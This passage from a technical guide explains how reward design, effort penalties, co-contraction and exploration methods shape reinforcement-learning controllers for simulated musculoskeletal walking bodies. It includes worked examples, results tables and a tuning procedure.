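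The researchers also capped every excitation at 0.5, which keeps activation below 0.5. The cap limits effort from the first training step, and no reward can outweigh it. It also halves the active strength of every muscle, so the knee muscle in the earlier example could produce 100 N·m instead of 200. That is acceptable for level walking, but the researchers removed both the cap and the effort cost for maximum-speed running.

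### Raising the weight only while the body walks well

To get past the clumsy phase, Schumacher and colleagues start with α at zero and adjust it after every episode:

1. Update a running average of the speed reward per episode, made up of 80% of the old average and 20% of the latest result.
2. If the average has been above the threshold for a while, raise α by a step Δα, which starts at 0.0009.
3. If the average has only recently risen above the threshold, leave α unchanged and multiply Δα by 0.9.
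4. If the average is below the threshold, lower α by Δα.

A second running average, s, separates cases 2 and 3. It moves a fifth of the way towards 1 after each episode in which performance is above the threshold, and a fifth of the way towards 0 otherwise. The weight rises only when s is above 0.5. After a long collapse, s is near 0 and takes four good episodes to pass 0.5, each of which cuts the step size Δα by 10%. Δα is then 66% of its former size, and after ten such collapses it is 1.5%. This stops the weight from swinging up and down forever.

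The algorithm box in the journal version has a plus sign in the last case, which would raise α when the body walks badly. In the accompanying text and the 2023 preprint, α falls in that case.

On small bodies the weight rose quickly and the increment shrank only once or twice. On complex bodies, walking collapsed many times before the increment was small enough, and the weight levelled off at a lower value. Low-effort gaits appeared only after the weight had been high for many training iterations.

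Changing the weight α creates a problem for algorithms that learn from stored experience. The researchers' algorithm keeps the last million steps in memory and trains on random samples from them. Suppose a stored step has an average cubed activation of 0.015 and α was 10 when it was stored, so the effort penalty was 0.15. If α is now 40, the penalty for the same movement should be 0.60. If steps kept their old penalties, identical movements would have different rewards depending on when they were stored. The researchers therefore compute the penalty only when they draw a step from memory, using the current α. An algorithm that discards its data after each update doesn't need this recalculation, though its estimates of future reward still lag behind a changing weight.

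### Results on four bodies

The table compares the trained policies with a reflex controller, which excites muscles according to simulated reflexes. The match is the share of the gait cycle in which the simulated curves stay within the human range. The last column gives the average distance covered on ten one-metre tiles with random slopes of up to 5 degrees. The policies had trained only on flat ground.

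| Body and controller | Match with human data | Average cubed activation | Distance on rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles, 2D, reflexes | 0.68 | 0.041 | 2.5 m |
| 18 muscles, 2D, RL | 0.67 | 0.013 | 10.4 m |
| 22 muscles, 3D, RL | 0.73 | 0.015 | 5.6 m |
| 90 muscles, 3D, RL | 0.50 | 0.017 | 10.6 m |
| MyoLeg, 80 muscles, 3D, RL | 0.43 | 0.013 | Not tested |

On the two-dimensional body, the policy matched human data as well as the reflex controller did and walked about four times as far. The difference may be larger than this, since the course was only 10 m long. The researchers still judged the reflex gait more natural, and its muscle activity was smoother. They could not get the reflex controller to walk stably on the other bodies. The 22-muscle body matched human data best but covered only about half the course, so a human-like gait on flat ground does not guarantee a robust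 one.

All the RL figures describe the most human-like policy found at any point in ten training runs. A policy taken from a single run at an arbitrary point will usually score lower.

MyoLeg, the MuJoCo body, did worse than the Hyfydy body of similar size. Its average return was also much lower, and its results varied more between training runs. Besides the tendons and muscle geometry compared earlier, the two bodies differ in foot contact and structure. Hyfydy lets three spheres under each foot sink slightly into the ground, whereas MuJoCo treats the contact as rigid. The Hyfydy body can bend between pelvis and trunk, while MyoLeg has a rigid trunk but jointed toes. Because all of these differ at once, it is unclear which of them explains the seven-point gap. The reward may also have affected the two bodies differently. Its pain term uses the simulator's own joint-stop torque, and the researchers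 had to exclude MyoLeg's kneecap joints from it to get good results. To find the cause, a modeller would have to change one component at a time, for example by making the Hyfydy body's tendons almost rigid and retraining it several times.

### Which parts of the reward mattered

Schumacher and colleagues retrained the bodies with parts of the reward removed, using ten runs per version. Without the adaptive term, the muscles stayed more active and the gait matched human data less well. Leaving out the pain costs gave the worst joint movements. A version without any effort cost also did worse, but the researchers had removed the excitation cap as well, so the effect of the penalty can't be separated from that of the cap.

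They also replaced the adaptive term with a constant effort weight, a metabolic cost or a cost of transport. Some of these led to low muscle activity, but the movement was less human-like. They suspect that saving energy is too weak an incentive for something as flexible as an RL policy. However, they had tuned the other weights to make the reward with the adaptive term match human data, so a metabolic cost might do better if the weights were tuned for it. The errors in metabolic models described in the previous section could also contribute to the less human-like movement.

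Raising the exponent on activation did not help, although an exponent of 10 gave the most human-like knee in Ackermann and van den Bogert's trajectory optimisation. Prescribing a stepping rhythm, fixing some joint angles or penalising trunk rotation produced stable gaits, but effort stayed high and the gaits looked unnatural.

A smaller study, Kim and Lee's *Learning Human-like Locomotion Based on Biological Actuation and Rewards* (2023), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about energy. They trained a 120-muscle humanoid without recordings. With no energy term, the humanoid fell at once, and with squared activation as the energy term, it could not move forward properly. It learned to walk when they began with a penalty on metabolic energy per unit time at every step, then switched to one on cost of transport, computed once at the end of each episode.

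Neither half worked alone. With only the penalty at every time step, the humanoid took four or five steps and improved no further. With only the cost of transport, it never learned to move forward. These failures fit the difference between effort per second and effort per metre described earlier. The penalty per second reduces flailing early in training but later discourages walking. Cost of transport favours covering distance, but a single number per episode gives an untrained policy little information about which action to change.

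The two studies differ in learning algorithm, simulator and reward. Schumacher and colleagues also used the exploration method from DEP-RL, which may have had some of the same effect as Kim and Lee's early energy penalty. Kim and Lee judged their gaits by eye. Their walker landed on the front of the foot and did not swing its arms.

Both studies found the starting posture important. When Kim and Lee's humanoid started with both feet on the ground, it learned to jump repeatedly with both legs. When it started each episode with a randomly chosen leg in the air, it learned to take alternating steps. Schumacher and colleagues also started with one leg raised.

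### Staged curricula

A modeller can introduce the reward terms in stages, an approach known as a curriculum, instead of adapting one weight. Weng, Hashemi and Arami (2021), in *Natural Walking With Musculoskeletal Models Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a two-dimensional body with 18 muscles. They trained it to stand, then to step on the spot, then to move forward. Only after that did they raise the penalties for instability, muscle activation and jerky movement, one after another in fixed steps. They trained the body again after each increase and kept the new weight only if the reward for forward movement had dropped by less than 5%.

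The joint angles of the resulting walk correlated with human ones at 0.95 for the hip and 0.83 for the knee, but at only 0.39 for the ankle, because the body walked on its toes. Its steps were also more symmetrical than those of two policies trained without the curriculum.

The 5% rule works much like the adaptive weight, since both raise a penalty only while the body still walks. The curriculum retrains to convergence at each weight, which makes each decision more reliable but takes longer. It also has seven reward terms to schedule, and Schumacher and colleagues expect that it would need retuning by hand for another body. The adaptive method ran on four bodies without changes.

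### Targets averaged over a stride

*FreeMusco* keeps its weights fixed and changes how it measures the error. A walking body departs from its target velocity, upright trunk and standing posture within every stride. Suppose its speed varies as a sine wave between 1.0 and 1.4 m/s, around a target of 1.2 m/s. The average speed matches the target, but a penalty on the error at each moment still averages 0.13 m/s. The body can lower this penalty only by suppressing the natural variation in speed within each stride.

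*FreeMusco* therefore compares averages over 32 control steps, which is about one second or nearly a full gait cycle. With this change, the humanoid walked at 1.16 m/s for a target of 1.2 m/s. With a penalty at each control step, it reached only 0.48 m/s and took short steps. Applying the same comparison to posture increased the range of hip motion from 24 to 33 degrees. The terms for energy use and facing direction still apply at every control step.

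Effort visibly influenced these gaits. The researchers also built a "Chimanoid", a humanoid with arms 20% longer and legs 30% shorter. Although its target posture was upright, it learned to trot on four limbs. When they lowered its energy target during walking, it switched from two legs to four, and it stayed on four when they raised the target again. The normal humanoid slowed down but remained on two legs.

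The humanoid walked with stiff, straight arms because the standing pose used as its posture target had straight elbows. A pose with slightly bent elbows reduced this. *FreeMusco* also lets the policy set muscle activation directly, without the lag, so its gaits lack one of the limits that muscles normally add.

### Making effort the goal and walking the limit

The adaptive weight in effect looks for the least effort among gaits that walk well enough. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, build this into the reward directly:

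r = 1 − (average cubed activation) / 0.125

The divisor is the highest value that a cap of 0.5 allows. Speed, ground force, joint-stop torque and the number of active muscles become limits. When the body exceeds them, the algorithm multiplies the reward for that step, and the value of everything after it, by

k = exp(−0.2 × total violation)

Each violation is a fraction of the relevant scale. For standing still, the speed violation is 1 and k is 0.82. With a discount of 0.99, standing forever with no effort is worth about 4.3. A walk within all the limits, with an average cubed activation of 0.015, earns 0.88 per step and is worth 88. Standing would be worth more than walking only if walking took almost the maximum effort. The weight of the violations rises from 0 to 0.2 over the first five million steps and then stays fixed.

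Milosevic and colleagues compared this with the adaptive weight on the three Hyfydy bodies, using three training runs each and a different gait score from the match above. Their method scored 76, 70 and 63% on the bodies with 18, 22 and 90 muscles, and the adaptive weight scored 76, 69 and 65%. Training was much steadier with their method. On the 90-muscle body, it reached its best score after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the adaptive weight, but the researchers caution against reading this as faster learning because neither method optimises the score.

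The method still needs tuning. The researchers searched extensively for the limits and had to use different lower-back torque limits for different bodies. But a limit in newton-metres is easier to interpret than an abstract weight, which can make a loose setting easier to spot. The knee's stop torque, for instance, is limited to 80 N·m, but the body leaning on its knee in the earlier example needed only 21 N·m, so the limit alone would not prevent that posture.

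### A tuning procedure

The following order combines the lessons of these studies, and the specific percentages are starting points.

1. Calculate what standing still earns, and what a body earns if it walks and then falls. If standing earns more than a short walk, change the speed reward before adding any effort cost.
2. Train without the effort cost until the body walks for whole episodes at the target speed. If it never does, start with one leg raised, improve the exploration or add a small energy penalty at every step, as Kim and Lee did.
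3. Average the effort over muscles and raise its weight slowly, for as long as the speed reward stays above about 90% of its best possible value.
4. Log speed, effort, joint-stop torque and ground force separately, since the total reward can rise while one of them gets worse.
5. Freeze the weight near the end and keep training, so that the policy's final behaviour fits one fixed reward.
6. Repeat with several random seeds, and report how the final policy was chosen.

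A speed slightly below target is a useful measure of the effort weight. Near 1.2 m/s, the speed reward falls by roughly d² when the body is d too slow. If walking 1 m/s faster adds e to the average effort, the best compromise is

d = α e / 2

With a weight of 30 and e = 0.01, the body settles at 1.05 m/s, about 0.15 m/s below the target. If the shortfall grows during training, the effort cost is starting to outweigh the task reward.

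The table lists other signs and the first change to try.

| Sign | Likely cause | First change |
|---|---|---|
| The body stands still and earns about 24% of the maximum speed reward | Effort weight too high too early | Start the weight at zero |
| The body walks at the right speed, but effort stays high | Effort weight too low, or high too briefly | Raise the weight and hold it longer |
| Walking collapses each time the weight rises | Steps too large for this body | Shrink the step after each collapse |
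| Rewards drift after a change of weight, though the movement stays the same | Old penalties in stored experience | Recompute the effort cost when sampling |
| The body jumps with both feet | Starting posture or poor exploration | Start with one leg raised |
| Effort is low, but the joint stops carry load | Pain cost too weak | Penalise the stop torque more |
| Steps are short and stiff, and the speed is far too low | Targets too strict at each moment | Average the error over a stride |

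## Detecting and reducing excess co-contraction

A simulated body can walk at the right speed without resting on its joint stops, yet waste most of its effort because opposing muscles pull against each other. This co-contraction doesn't always show in the joint angles. In Miller and colleagues' running simulations, it more than doubled the energy use of a gait that closely followed the recordings. People also co-contract, often to stay upright, so a modeller has to remove the excess without making the body fall.

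### Many force patterns for one torque

The torques at all the joints follow from the muscle forces through one matrix equation:

τ = R F

Here F lists the muscle forces and R is the moment-arm matrix, with a row for each joint, a column for each muscle, and a zero wherever a muscle does not cross a joint. If a list of forces N satisfies R N = 0, adding it to F does not change any joint torque. These lists form the null space of R.

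The null space has at least as many dimensions as the number of muscles minus the number of joints. *Fast Muscle-Driven Whole-Body Motion Tracking with a Differentiable World Model* (He, Bakowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers trained for a body with 694 muscles and 33 independent joints, which leaves at least 661 dimensions. A controller can use only part of this space, because no muscle can push or exceed its maximum force.

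The smallest example is one joint with two opposing muscles. Each has a moment arm of 0.04 m and a maximum force of 2,000 N, so it can produce 80 N·m at its optimal length. The null space consists of all pairs of equal forces, since these cancel. The task requires 20 N·m, and the table shows three ways to produce it. The damping from the force-velocity curve is calculated for fibres 10 cm long with a maximum speed of ten lengths per second.

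| Activations | Net torque | Sum of squares | Sum of cubes | Damping (N·m per rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0 | 20 N·m | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 1.6 |
| 0.30 and 0.05 | 20 N·m | 0.0925 | 0.0271 | 2.2 |
| 0.75 and 0.50 | 20 N·m | 0.8125 | 0.5469 | 8.0 |

The last pattern adds 1,000 N to both muscles. Compared with the first pattern, it has 13 times the squared effort, 35 times the cubed effort, and five times the joint damping.

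Co-contraction can also stiffen the joint, so that it resists displacement as well as motion. In a Hill-type muscle with a rigid tendon, the added stiffness depends on fibre length. Fibres shorter than the optimal length pull harder when stretched, which pulls the joint back. At the optimal length the force-length curve is flat, so activation adds no stiffness. Beyond it, active force drops with stretch, so more activation makes the joint less stable.

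Some null-space patterns move load between two similar muscles on the same side of a joint. This is not co-contraction, and it leaves both the torque and the damping almost unchanged.

### Why learned controllers co-contract

A reward for speed alone scores the three patterns in the table equally. Training then favours the wasteful one because its extra damping slows a fall in the 10 or 20 ms between commands, and a fall usually ends the episode and loses all later reward. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledged in their 2023 walking study that the gaits from their earlier method, DEP-RL, had high levels of co-contraction and bent several joints too far.

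Many policies also start out co-contracting. He and colleagues, for example, keep excitations between 0 and 1 by passing the network's output through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns an output of zero into 0.5. An untrained network whose outputs are close to zero therefore excites every muscle to about half its maximum, and a reward without an effort term does little to discourage this.

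The random noise that RL adds to commands for exploration is another cause. Schumacher and colleagues worked out in *DEP-RL* what happens when n actuators replace a single one and each has 1/n of its maximum force. If the noise in each actuator is independent and has variance σ², the variance of the total force is

σ² / n

With 600 actuators, the random force on the joint is typically about 4% as large as with one, so every muscle twitches but the limb hardly moves. Raising the noise has limited use because excitations cannot go below 0 or above 1. Researchers who tuned several kinds of noise to move a simulated arm as widely as possible ended up with commands close to these two extremes.

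The lower limit on excitation also biases the noise upward. Suppose the policy sets a muscle's excitation to zero and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. The simulator raises negative excitations to zero, so the average excitation is 0.1/√(2π), or about 0.04, instead of zero. The average activation is higher still, because muscles switch on faster than they switch off. He and colleagues found that this noise added a steady co-contraction to every muscle that the policy kept silent. They replaced it with noise from a Beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, and centred it on the policy's command.

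### The case for co-contraction

Hogan (1984), in *Adaptive Control of Mechanical Impedance by Coactivation of Antagonist Muscles*, argued that people tense opposing muscles to control how strongly a joint resists disturbances. The example was a forearm held upright, which gravity pulls further over as soon as it tilts. Hogan modelled the net torque of the two muscle groups at the elbow as

T (u₁ − u₂) − K (u₁ + u₂) θ

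where u₁ and u₂ are the activities of the two groups, from 0 to 1, θ is the tilt, T is the maximum torque of one group and K is its stiffness when fully active. The difference in activity sets the torque and the sum sets the stiffness, so a person can control the two separately. For small tilts, gravity adds a torque of m g l θ, where m is the mass of the forearm and hand and l is the distance from the elbow to their centre of mass. The arm therefore stays up without any correction from the nervous system if

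K (u₁ + u₂) > m g l

Reflexes and voluntary corrections could also hold the arm up and would use less energy, but they act after a delay, and a strong correction that arrives late makes the arm oscillate. Stiffness from co-contraction acts immediately but uses more metabolic energy. When Hogan minimised a combination of energy use and squared tilt, the solution included co-contraction. In an experiment, people holding their forearms upright also co-contracted.

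Trajectory optimisation usually leaves out the benefit of stiffness. It plans one movement without disturbances, so at a single joint, an opposing muscle only adds effort. These simulations predict too little co-contraction, whereas a speed reward produces too much. In both cases, the objective leaves out one side of the trade-off between stability and effort.

Koelewijn and Van Den Bogert (2022), in *Antagonistic co-contraction can minimize muscular effort in systems with uncertainty*, tested what happens when disturbances enter the simulation. Two identical muscles balanced an upright pendulum, a 1 kg mass on a 50 cm rod, for 20 seconds. Every 0.1 seconds, the simulation drew a new random torque of up to 100 N·m and applied it to the base. The average deviation from upright could be at most 5 degrees. Each muscle received

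u = u₀ ± (K_P θ + K_D ω)

where u₀ is a constant excitation of both muscles, θ and ω are the pendulum's angle and angular velocity a short time earlier, and K_P and K_D set how strongly the muscles correct them. The optimiser looked for the values that minimised mean squared excitation. In a second version, u₀ stayed at the lowest value that the simulator allows, 0.01.

| Delay of the feedback | Effort with feedback only | Effort with co-contraction allowed |
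|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.0499 | 0.0499 |
| 5 ms | 0.0670 | 0.0641 |
| 10 ms | 0.120 | 0.0957 |
| 15 ms | Too imprecise | 0.134 |
| 25 ms | Too imprecise | 0.207 |

With a feedback delay of 10 ms, co-contraction lowered the effort by 20%. The steady excitation made the joint resist disturbances, so corrections could be gentler and peaks in activation were lower. Squared effort penalises peaks heavily, so constant low activity can take less effort than occasional bursts. Co-contraction also lowered the effort when the muscle was slower. With no feedback delay but an activation time constant of 30 ms instead of 10 ms, the effort was 0.0879 with co-contraction and 0.0934 without.

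The result shows that co-contraction can be worthwhile, but the researchers did not try to reproduce a real situation. The random torques were up to 20 times the largest gravitational torque on this pendulum. With torques of at most 75 N·m and no delay, the best solution had no co-contraction. Still, the delays that made co-contraction worthwhile are shorter than those of human reflexes. They are also in the range of an RL policy running at 50 Hz, which holds each command for 20 ms and so acts on information that is 10 ms old on average.

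In *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning*, Berret and Jean (2020) obtain co-contraction by choosing muscle commands in advance for a limb subject to random disturbances. *Co-contraction embodies uncertainty* notes that models with ideal feedback predict little co-contraction, because correcting errors as they occur takes less effort, and that people co-contract more on uneven ground than on flat ground.

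### A test on slippery ground

An RL experiment tested the stability argument on a walking body with 92 muscles. The researchers first trained a policy to imitate one young man's walk at 1.34 m/s, then retrained it in several versions. One version minimised squared activation, and the others also had to reach a target stiffness at the hip, knee and ankle. All versions trained on ground with normal friction and reproduced the recorded walk almost equally well. The researchers then tested each policy on five slippery surfaces, with 100 attempts of 20 seconds on each.

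| Training objective, besides imitation | Co-contraction index, thigh | Co-contraction index, shank | Attempts without a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squared activation | 35.0 | 11.3 | 22.8% |
| Low stiffness target | 39.8 | 13.5 | 40.6% |
| Medium stiffness target | 45.8 | 14.0 | 62.4% |
| High stiffness target | 45.3 | 16.9 | 74.0% |

Measurements on healthy young adults give a co-contraction index of about 40 for the thigh and 20 for the shank. The policy that only saved effort therefore co-contracted less than people do, and it also fell most often.

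The most informative version had no stiffness target. It minimised squared activation like the first policy, but trained on ground whose friction changed randomly between episodes. It co-contracted more than the first policy and fell least often of all, so an effort penalty does not prevent useful co-contraction if the body needs it during training. However, it also landed with a flatter foot and kept its centre of mass closer to the leading foot, so co-contraction was not the only reason for its success.

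The evidence is weaker for other disturbances. On uneven ground, with ten attempts per condition, the differences between the policies were not statistically significant. The experiment also used only one person's walk.

A low-effort gait can still be stable. Schumacher and colleagues' 18-muscle walker was more economical than the reflex controller and steadier on rough ground. Its policy was free to change the walker's steps, whereas the policies on slippery ground had learned to follow a recorded walk, so stiffening was one of the few ways they could prevent a fall.

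### Co-contraction from smoothness alone

Ganji (2026), in *A Tuning-Free Variational Framework for Muscle Redundancy Resolution*, derives co-contraction without noise, stiffness or an effort cost. At every step, the rule selects the activations that produce the required torque and differ least from the previous ones:

a(t) = the activations closest to a(t − 1) that satisfy A a = τ(t), each between 0 and 1

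The main example is an elbow with two muscles that bend it and one, the triceps, that straightens it. In arbitrary units, A = [2.0, 1.5, −2.5]. The required bending torque rises from 0 to 2.5 and falls back to 0.

While the torque rises, the triceps stays inactive and the two muscles that bend the elbow reach activations of 0.8 and 0.6. Relaxing these two muscles or activating the triceps can then lower the torque, and the smallest total change in activation combines both. When the torque returns to zero, the two bending muscles are still at 0.4 and 0.3, and the triceps has risen to 0.5. Four standard rules that minimise a quantity at each moment, such as squared activation, never activate the triceps in this task.

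Ganji compared the rule with recordings of ten people who slowly bent and straightened their elbows. Predicted and measured triceps activity correlated at 0.68 without a load and 0.73 with a 1.36 kg load. The model leaves out activation lag and the muscle curves, and it uses round numbers instead of measured moment arms. Ganji proves a theorem about when the triceps must become active, but the theorem assumes that the two bending muscles are fully active, which they never are in the main example.

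The rule has no effort weight to tune, but it minimises the squared change in activation. Many RL rewards contain a similar penalty on abrupt commands. The example shows that using this penalty alone can leave the muscles tense after the need for torque has passed. A real arm relaxes after such a movement, and the model needs an effort term to do the same.

### Measuring co-contraction

Researchers usually measure co-contraction with an index computed from the activity of two opposing muscles. *A comparative analysis of co-contraction indices using synthetic EMG data* (Carey, De Groote and Sawers, 2026) compares six common indices. In the table, "low" is the activity of the less active muscle at each moment and "high" is that of the more active one. The last two columns apply each index to the patterns from the worked example, held constant over time.

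| Index | Formula | 0.30 and 0.05 | 0.75 and 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ratio | total low / total high | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Falconer-Winter | 2 × total low / total of both | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Thoroughman-Shadmehr | average low / largest (high − low) | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Unnithan-Frost | average low | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Rudolph | average of (low / high) × (low + high) | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| Temporal | share of time with both muscles above a threshold, here 0.1 | 0% | 100% |

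The simple ratio, the Falconer-Winter index and the Thoroughman-Shadmehr index measure how similar the two signals are, regardless of their size. Halving both activations in the last column leaves these three values unchanged but halves the Unnithan-Frost and Rudolph values. In a simulator with a minimum activation, two resting muscles at 0.01 each therefore have a Falconer-Winter index of 1, the highest possible value, although they use almost no effort.

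Values from different co-contraction indices are not comparable. Carey and colleagues got values from 0.25 to 0.77 when they applied different indices to the same pair of partly overlapping signals. The choice of index can change the conclusion, as *Differences in lower limb co-contraction calculations vary clinical interpretation* found for children walking on a treadmill in water.

A co-contraction index is also only a rough guide to joint stiffness. *How Well Do Commonly Used Co-contraction Indices Approximate Lower Limb Joint Stiffness* (Li, Shourijeh and colleagues, 2021) compared the Rudolph and Falconer-Winter indices with the joint stiffness in muscle models of two people who had had a stroke. The Rudolph index followed the stiffness more closely.

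Muscles that cross two joints also make excess co-contraction harder to detect. A hamstring that extends the hip also bends the knee, so it opposes the muscles that straighten the knee even when its force is needed at the hip. This is probably one reason the policy that minimised squared activation still had a thigh index of 35. An index for one pair of muscles cannot separate this useful activity from waste.

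A simulation allows a better measure, because the modeller knows every torque and every muscle's strength. For each moment of the gait, an optimiser can find the activations b that produce the same joint torques in the same posture with the least effort. The excess is then

X = total of Σ aᵢ² over the gait cycle / total of Σ bᵢ² over the gait cycle

X is 13 for the heavy pattern and 1.5 for the light one in the worked example. Totals over the cycle are more reliable than a ratio at each moment, which becomes very large whenever the required torque is close to zero. The result depends on the chosen exponent, and the calculation ignores activation lag, so even an economical gait will have an X somewhat above 1.

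### Comparing activation with EMG

Modellers compare simulated muscle activations with electromyography (EMG), which records the electrical activity of muscles. This comparison is a poor test for co-contraction because the EMG voltage also depends on the position of the electrodes and the tissue under them. Researchers therefore divide the voltage by a reference value, often the highest value during the same task. After division by that maximum, a muscle whose activation varies between 0.4 and 0.8 looks the same as one whose activation varies between 0.1 and 0.2.

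Adding 0.3 to the activation of every muscle throughout the gait cycle makes the gait far more wasteful but leaves every correlation with EMG unchanged, so correlation can't detect this kind of co-contraction. Dividing EMG by its value during a separately measured maximum voluntary contraction preserves the level of activation, but only if the person contracts the muscle as hard as possible.

A low correlation with EMG does show that a controller has chosen an unusual pattern from the null space. *RLMuscle* (Li et al.) compared four muscle groups of a walking body with EMG from 13 people and found an average correlation of −0.04. When the network that converts torques into activations was also trained to match EMG, the correlation rose to 0.97 and the walk did not change. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) found a similar effect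 in a 700-muscle body, using ten recorded muscles. The correlation was 0.48 for policies that only imitated the movement, 0.57 with a penalty on power and 0.97 with EMG in the training objective. The high values show that the body can walk with human-like muscle activity, but they are not predictions, because training rewarded agreement with EMG. The small gain from the power penalty suggests that saving energy alone does not lead to the human pattern.

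### Separating useful co-contraction from waste

The most direct test for excess co-contraction is to reduce it and see whether the body falls more often. A modeller can continue training a policy with a higher effort weight, then expose the old and new versions to the same pushes, slippery patches and slopes. If effort drops and the body stays up as often as before, the lost activity was unnecessary. If the body falls more often, some of that activity was useful, at least for disturbances of that size.

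Timing also helps distinguish useful co-contraction from excess. People who catch a ball briefly tense opposing muscles at the wrist and elbow around the impact. Useful co-contraction in a gait should likewise be concentrated where the body is vulnerable, for example as a foot lands, and should increase on difficult ground. Activity that stays at the same level in every muscle throughout the gait cycle more likely comes from noise, the network's initialization or a missing effort term. Running the policy without exploration noise shows how much of this activity the noise adds directly.

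Noise and starting values are the safest causes of excess co-contraction to correct, because correcting them removes nothing useful from the gait. The modeller can use noise that stays within the allowed range and initialize the network to output low excitations instead of 0.5. An effort penalty can then remove the remaining excess co-contraction, preferably with a weight that rises only while the model walks well.

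Penalizing cubed activation does little to reduce low, constant co-contraction. An inactive muscle that rises to 0.05 adds only 0.000125 to the sum of cubes, whereas the average muscle in Schumacher and colleagues' walkers contributes about 0.015. With squared activation, the same rise adds 0.0025, 20 times as much. The weakness of the cubed penalty at low activation may be why Schumacher and colleagues also needed to penalize the number of muscles with activation above 0.15, though that threshold is too high to catch activity at 0.05.

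Training should include disturbances from the moment the effort penalty starts to rise. On flat, predictable ground, a strong penalty removes stiffness that the body would need elsewhere. This happened to the policy that fell in more than three quarters of its attempts on slippery ground. The disturbances should resemble those the body is meant to handle, since excessive ones will teach it to stay tense all the time. Letting the policy command muscle groups or reflexes instead of single muscles can also reduce excess co-contraction, because it removes much of the null space from the search.

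## Choosing what the controller commands

Letting a policy command muscle groups or reflexes instead of single muscles reduces wasted effort and affects whether training finds a good gait. Most of the policies described so far set the excitation of every muscle many times per second, which gives them the most freedom but makes useful movements hard to discover by trial and error.

### Why random changes to many muscles hardly move the body

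When RL adds exploration noise independently to each muscle, most of the noise cancels, as in the earlier calculation with 600 actuators. This reduces how much joints such as the knee move during exploration.

Suppose 40 equal muscles cross a knee, 20 on each side, and each can produce 5 N·m. All of them are moderately active. If every activation changes independently by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical change in the net torque is

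0.1 × 5 × √40 ≈ 3.2 N·m

If the 20 muscles on one side instead all rise by 0.1 while the 20 on the other side all fall by 0.1, the change is

0.1 × 5 × 40 = 20 N·m

Random changes also cancel over time. Suppose the shin and foot have a moment of inertia of 0.4 kg·m² about the knee and the algorithm draws new random changes every 10 ms. Ignoring gravity, damping and the activation lag, a steady 20 N·m turns the knee by about 14 degrees in a tenth of a second, while the independent changes typically turn it by 0.8 degrees. Cancellation between muscles reduces the rotation by a factor of 6.3, and cancellation over time reduces it by a further factor of 2.7. A policy that only tries deviations of about a degree is unlikely to discover a leg swing.

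Noise that varies slowly cancels less from one moment to the next, but it cancels just as much between muscles. In *DEP-RL*, Schumacher and colleagues replaced the two torque commands of a simulated arm with up to 600 commands, averaging half of them into each torque. Although they tuned several kinds of noise for each version, including slowly varying ones, the hand covered less of its reachable area as the number of commands grew.

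Standard RL algorithms do badly on bodies with many muscles. In *MSK-Bench*, which uses a body with 416 muscles, PPO and SAC never succeeded at any of the six locomotion tasks, which include walking and running. Over all 22 tasks, PPO succeeded in 3% of attempts, SAC in 13% and DEP-RL in 48%.

### Exploring with coordinated commands

DEP-RL leaves the policy's commands unchanged but explores with coordinated muscle activity. DEP stands for differential extrinsic plasticity, a rule from research on self-organising robots. The rule sets the muscle commands a from the muscle lengths s:

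a = tanh(κ C s + h)

Here κ is a fixed amplification, h is a bias that keeps strong commands from holding a joint at its limit, and C is a matrix that starts at zero and changes as the body moves:

τ dC/dt = −ṡ(t) ṡ(t − Δt)ᵀ − C

The dots mark rates of change, Δt is a short delay, and τ sets how fast C adapts. If muscle i tends to shorten just after muscle j has lengthened, the entry of C that links them becomes positive, so the rule excites muscle i the next time muscle j is long. Muscles on the same side of a joint shorten together, so the rule soon excites them together and the limb makes large movements. The rule requires no anatomical information beyond which command shortens which muscle.

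The body moved chaotically when Schumacher and colleagues added the rule's commands to the policy's, so they alternated the two instead. The rule takes over at random moments for a fixed time, and it also controls the body alone at the start of training. The finished policy runs without the rule.

The benefit is largest when rewards are rare. In the earlier hopping task, which gave no reward below a certain height, the same algorithm without the rule never received a reward. But better exploration does not by itself make movement human-like. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that their motions do not yet match human motor control and suggest adding natural cost terms. Their later walking study added such terms and produced fairly human-like walking from policies that still commanded every muscle directly.

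Other methods coordinate the noise differently. *Diff-Muscle* (2026) describes Lattice, which adds noise inside the policy network so that muscles the policy has learned to use together also vary together. According to *MyoChallenge 2025* (2026), the second-place team in a simulated table-tennis contest spread part of its noise along predefined muscle groups and kept some independent noise for each muscle. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* uses a learned estimate of future reward to shift randomly sampled commands towards better ones, without grouping the muscles.

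Kong and Oishi (2026), in *Burden, Bounty, or Bliss?*, take the opposite approach to DEP-RL by varying the commands of a 700-muscle body along the null space, so that the joint forces hardly change. With references adapted to the muscles, this reduced the average number of training samples needed to first complete a recorded movement from 11.0 million to 8.1 million. It works because the body already has a recorded movement to follow and only has to find suitable muscle patterns, so large deviations mostly make it fall. A body that must discover walking by itself needs those deviations.

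### Muscle synergies

A muscle synergy is a group of muscles that act together in fixed proportions. Recordings of human walking suggest that a few synergies can describe most muscle activity. A policy that commands synergies outputs one coefficient per group, and a fixed matrix expands the coefficients into muscle excitations. A random change to a coefficient shifts the excitations of all the muscles in the group together, so the changes do not cancel.

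*Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation*, published in March 2026, tested this on a three-dimensional body with 90 muscles. The researchers recorded one 28-year-old man walking and estimated the activity of 40 leg muscles by finding the smallest squared commands that reproduced his motion. They condensed the result into ten synergies. The policy output 30 numbers: ten synergy coefficients for each leg and one command for each of ten trunk and pelvis muscles. For comparison, they trained a policy that commanded all 90 muscles separately. The reward combined speed, effort, head stability and joint limits.

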